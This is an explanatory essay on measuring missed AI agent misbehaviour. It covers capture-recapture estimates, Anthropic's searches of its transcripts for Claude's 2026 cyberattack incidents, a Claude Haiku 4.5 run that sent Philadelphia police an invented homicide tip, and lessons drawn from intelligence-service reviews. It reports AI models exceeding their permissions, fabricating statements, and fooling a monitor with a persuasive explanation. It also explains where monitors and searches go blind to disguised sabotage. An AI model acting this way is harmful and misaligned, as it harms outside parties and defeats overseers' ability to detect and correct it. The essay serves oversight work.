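The method assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a case found in one is no more likely to be found in the other. It also works best when all cases are about equally easy to find. Sabotage is unlikely to meet either condition. Suppose there are 60 cases, 20 clumsy and 40 well disguised, and each search finds 90% of the clumsy ones but only 10% of the disguised ones. Each search then finds 22 cases, with about 17 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 29. Together the searches have found about 27 cases, so the team thinks that about two remain, when the actual number is about 33.

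The estimate leaves out disguised cases that neither search can find, so the two searches should rely on different evidence. One could check network logs for connections to unknown addresses, while the other examines the agent's actions. Two language models that read the agent's reasoning would be a poor choice, since a persuasive explanation, like the one that misled Anthropic's monitor, could fool them both. But the estimate will be too high if one search mostly covers coding tasks and the other mostly covers web browsing, because they will have few cases in common.

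### Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts

Anthropic searched its stored transcripts several times in 2026, and each search revealed a limit of the previous one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the September search.

| Announced | What Anthropic searched | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access | Three incidents, involving six runs |
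| 9 September | A set of transcripts that the July search had missed | A fourth incident, from January |
| 9 September | About 481 million transcripts, which a first scan narrowed to 9.2 million for Claude to review | The same four incidents, and no others as severe |

Anthropic began its first search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, but nothing had prompted Anthropic to look before. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally relied on automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample of 3,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 12% chance of including any of the six.

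The July search missed some transcripts because Anthropic was in a hurry to disclose the incidents and relied on AI agents to find the relevant material. It discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator. The missing transcripts were not in the set that Anthropic scanned, so neither reading that set more carefully nor comparing two searches of it would have revealed the gap. A developer should start with an inventory of everything its agents ran, including tests built by outside partners, and then decide what to leave out.

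The scan of 481 million transcripts was a serious attempt to fix this. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and kept about 2% of the transcripts, or 9.2 million. Claude read these because people would have needed about 1.5 million hours to do it.

The scan found all four known incidents again, which amounts to a small seeded test. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a search with a hit rate of only 47% would find all four about one time in 20, and the engineers knew about these incidents when they designed the scan. The first stage also set aside some 472 million transcripts. If someone drew 3,000 of those at random and found nothing wrong, the full set could still contain 472,000 bad ones. The scan is good evidence that Anthropic's archive does not contain many more attacks like the four already known, but much weaker evidence about other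 kinds of harm.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four other kinds of misbehaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was asked to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model filled in the police tip form.

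Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Claude's instructions had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for breaches of those rules might have had no clear reason to flag the run.

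| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip. | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it. | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police. | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic and the police make it public. | 83 |

These dates come mainly from The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic's own report dates the notification to 8 October, after the company had completed a technical review. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

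Most of the delay was in detection. If Anthropic had called the police within an hour of discovering the tip, they would have heard only nine days sooner. The police could not have alerted Anthropic, because their website had marked the tip as spam and nobody had forwarded it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they learned of it from Anthropic. The spam filter kept detectives from wasting time on a false lead, but it also hid the tip from the people most likely to complain about it. An AI developer cannot count on outsiders to report what its reviewers miss when the harm is small or the recipient has its own filters.

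The incident also shows that what a search finds depends on where it looks. The false tip was five days old when Anthropic began its first search, but the company was looking at cybersecurity tests. The tip doesn't contradict the September statement that no other cases were as severe, because Anthropic considers the tip much less serious than the four attacks. Minor cases are still worth finding because they are more common than disasters and can be evidence of how a model might behave when more is at stake, as when a model sends an invented statement to the police.

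According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has since built tools that, in its own tests, blocked all the cases in its October report. It has also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. To confirm that, it would need seeded tests using cases that the engineers who built the tools have never seen.

### What intelligence services learn about their misses

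Intelligence services learn of their worst misses because wars and attacks are impossible to overlook. Inquiries then reconstruct the failure, often in great depth, as the Agranat Commission did for the 1973 Yom Kippur War and the 9/11 Commission did for the 2001 attacks. Explaining one failure does not show what share of threats a service detects, because nobody counts the plots that failed or were abandoned without the service noticing.

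AI developers have begun to allow similar inquiries. Anthropic has agreed to let METR interview employees and read transcripts from outside the period of the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. But subtle sabotage of a company's code may never cause a visible disaster, so developers have less reason than intelligence services to assume they will learn of their worst misses.

Some services also track how accurate their forecasts are. In their study of Canadian analysts, Mandel and Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from strategic intelligence reports against what later happened. They found that the analysts were very good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. A common measure for this is the Brier score, which averages the squared error of each forecast:

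score for one forecast = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The score of the British official who denied every prediction of war between 1903 and 1950 shows a weakness of tracking accuracy when disasters are rare.

| Forecast of war each year | Average score over 48 years |
|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.042 |
| Always 30% | 0.107 |
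| 5% in peaceful years, 30% in the two years when war began | 0.023 |

The forecaster who gave useful warnings scores best, but the one who never warned comes fairly close and easily beats the one who worried every year. The problem is worse for transcripts, because dangerous ones are far rarer than wars. Tracking also covers only the questions analysts thought to ask, so an intelligence service can have an excellent record and still miss an attack that none of its forecasts mentioned.

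Review teams could still benefit from it if they score difficult cases separately. Reviewers would write down a probability of danger each time they close a doubtful flag, and an investigator would later examine some of those cases thoroughly. If reviewers gave 200 closed flags a 2% probability of danger each, about four should turn out to be dangerous. If 12 do, the reviewers are closing flags too readily. An intelligence analyst may wait years to learn whether a judgment was right, and may never learn if an enemy changes its mind, but an investigator can often use the logs to establish within hours what an agent did.

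AI overseers can get other feedback that intelligence analysts cannot. They can plant realistic attacks and measure the hit rate of every step from monitor to responder, whereas an intelligence service that planted convincing false reports of invasions might start a war. They can also run a new monitor on old incidents, as Anthropic did with three of its four incidents. When they learn of a new warning sign, they can search all their agents' past actions for it. Intelligence services can search old files too, but those contain only what someone collected at the time.

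All of this requires developers to keep their transcripts. Anthropic found the January incident in August because it still had the transcripts. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would no longer have had the ones from January.
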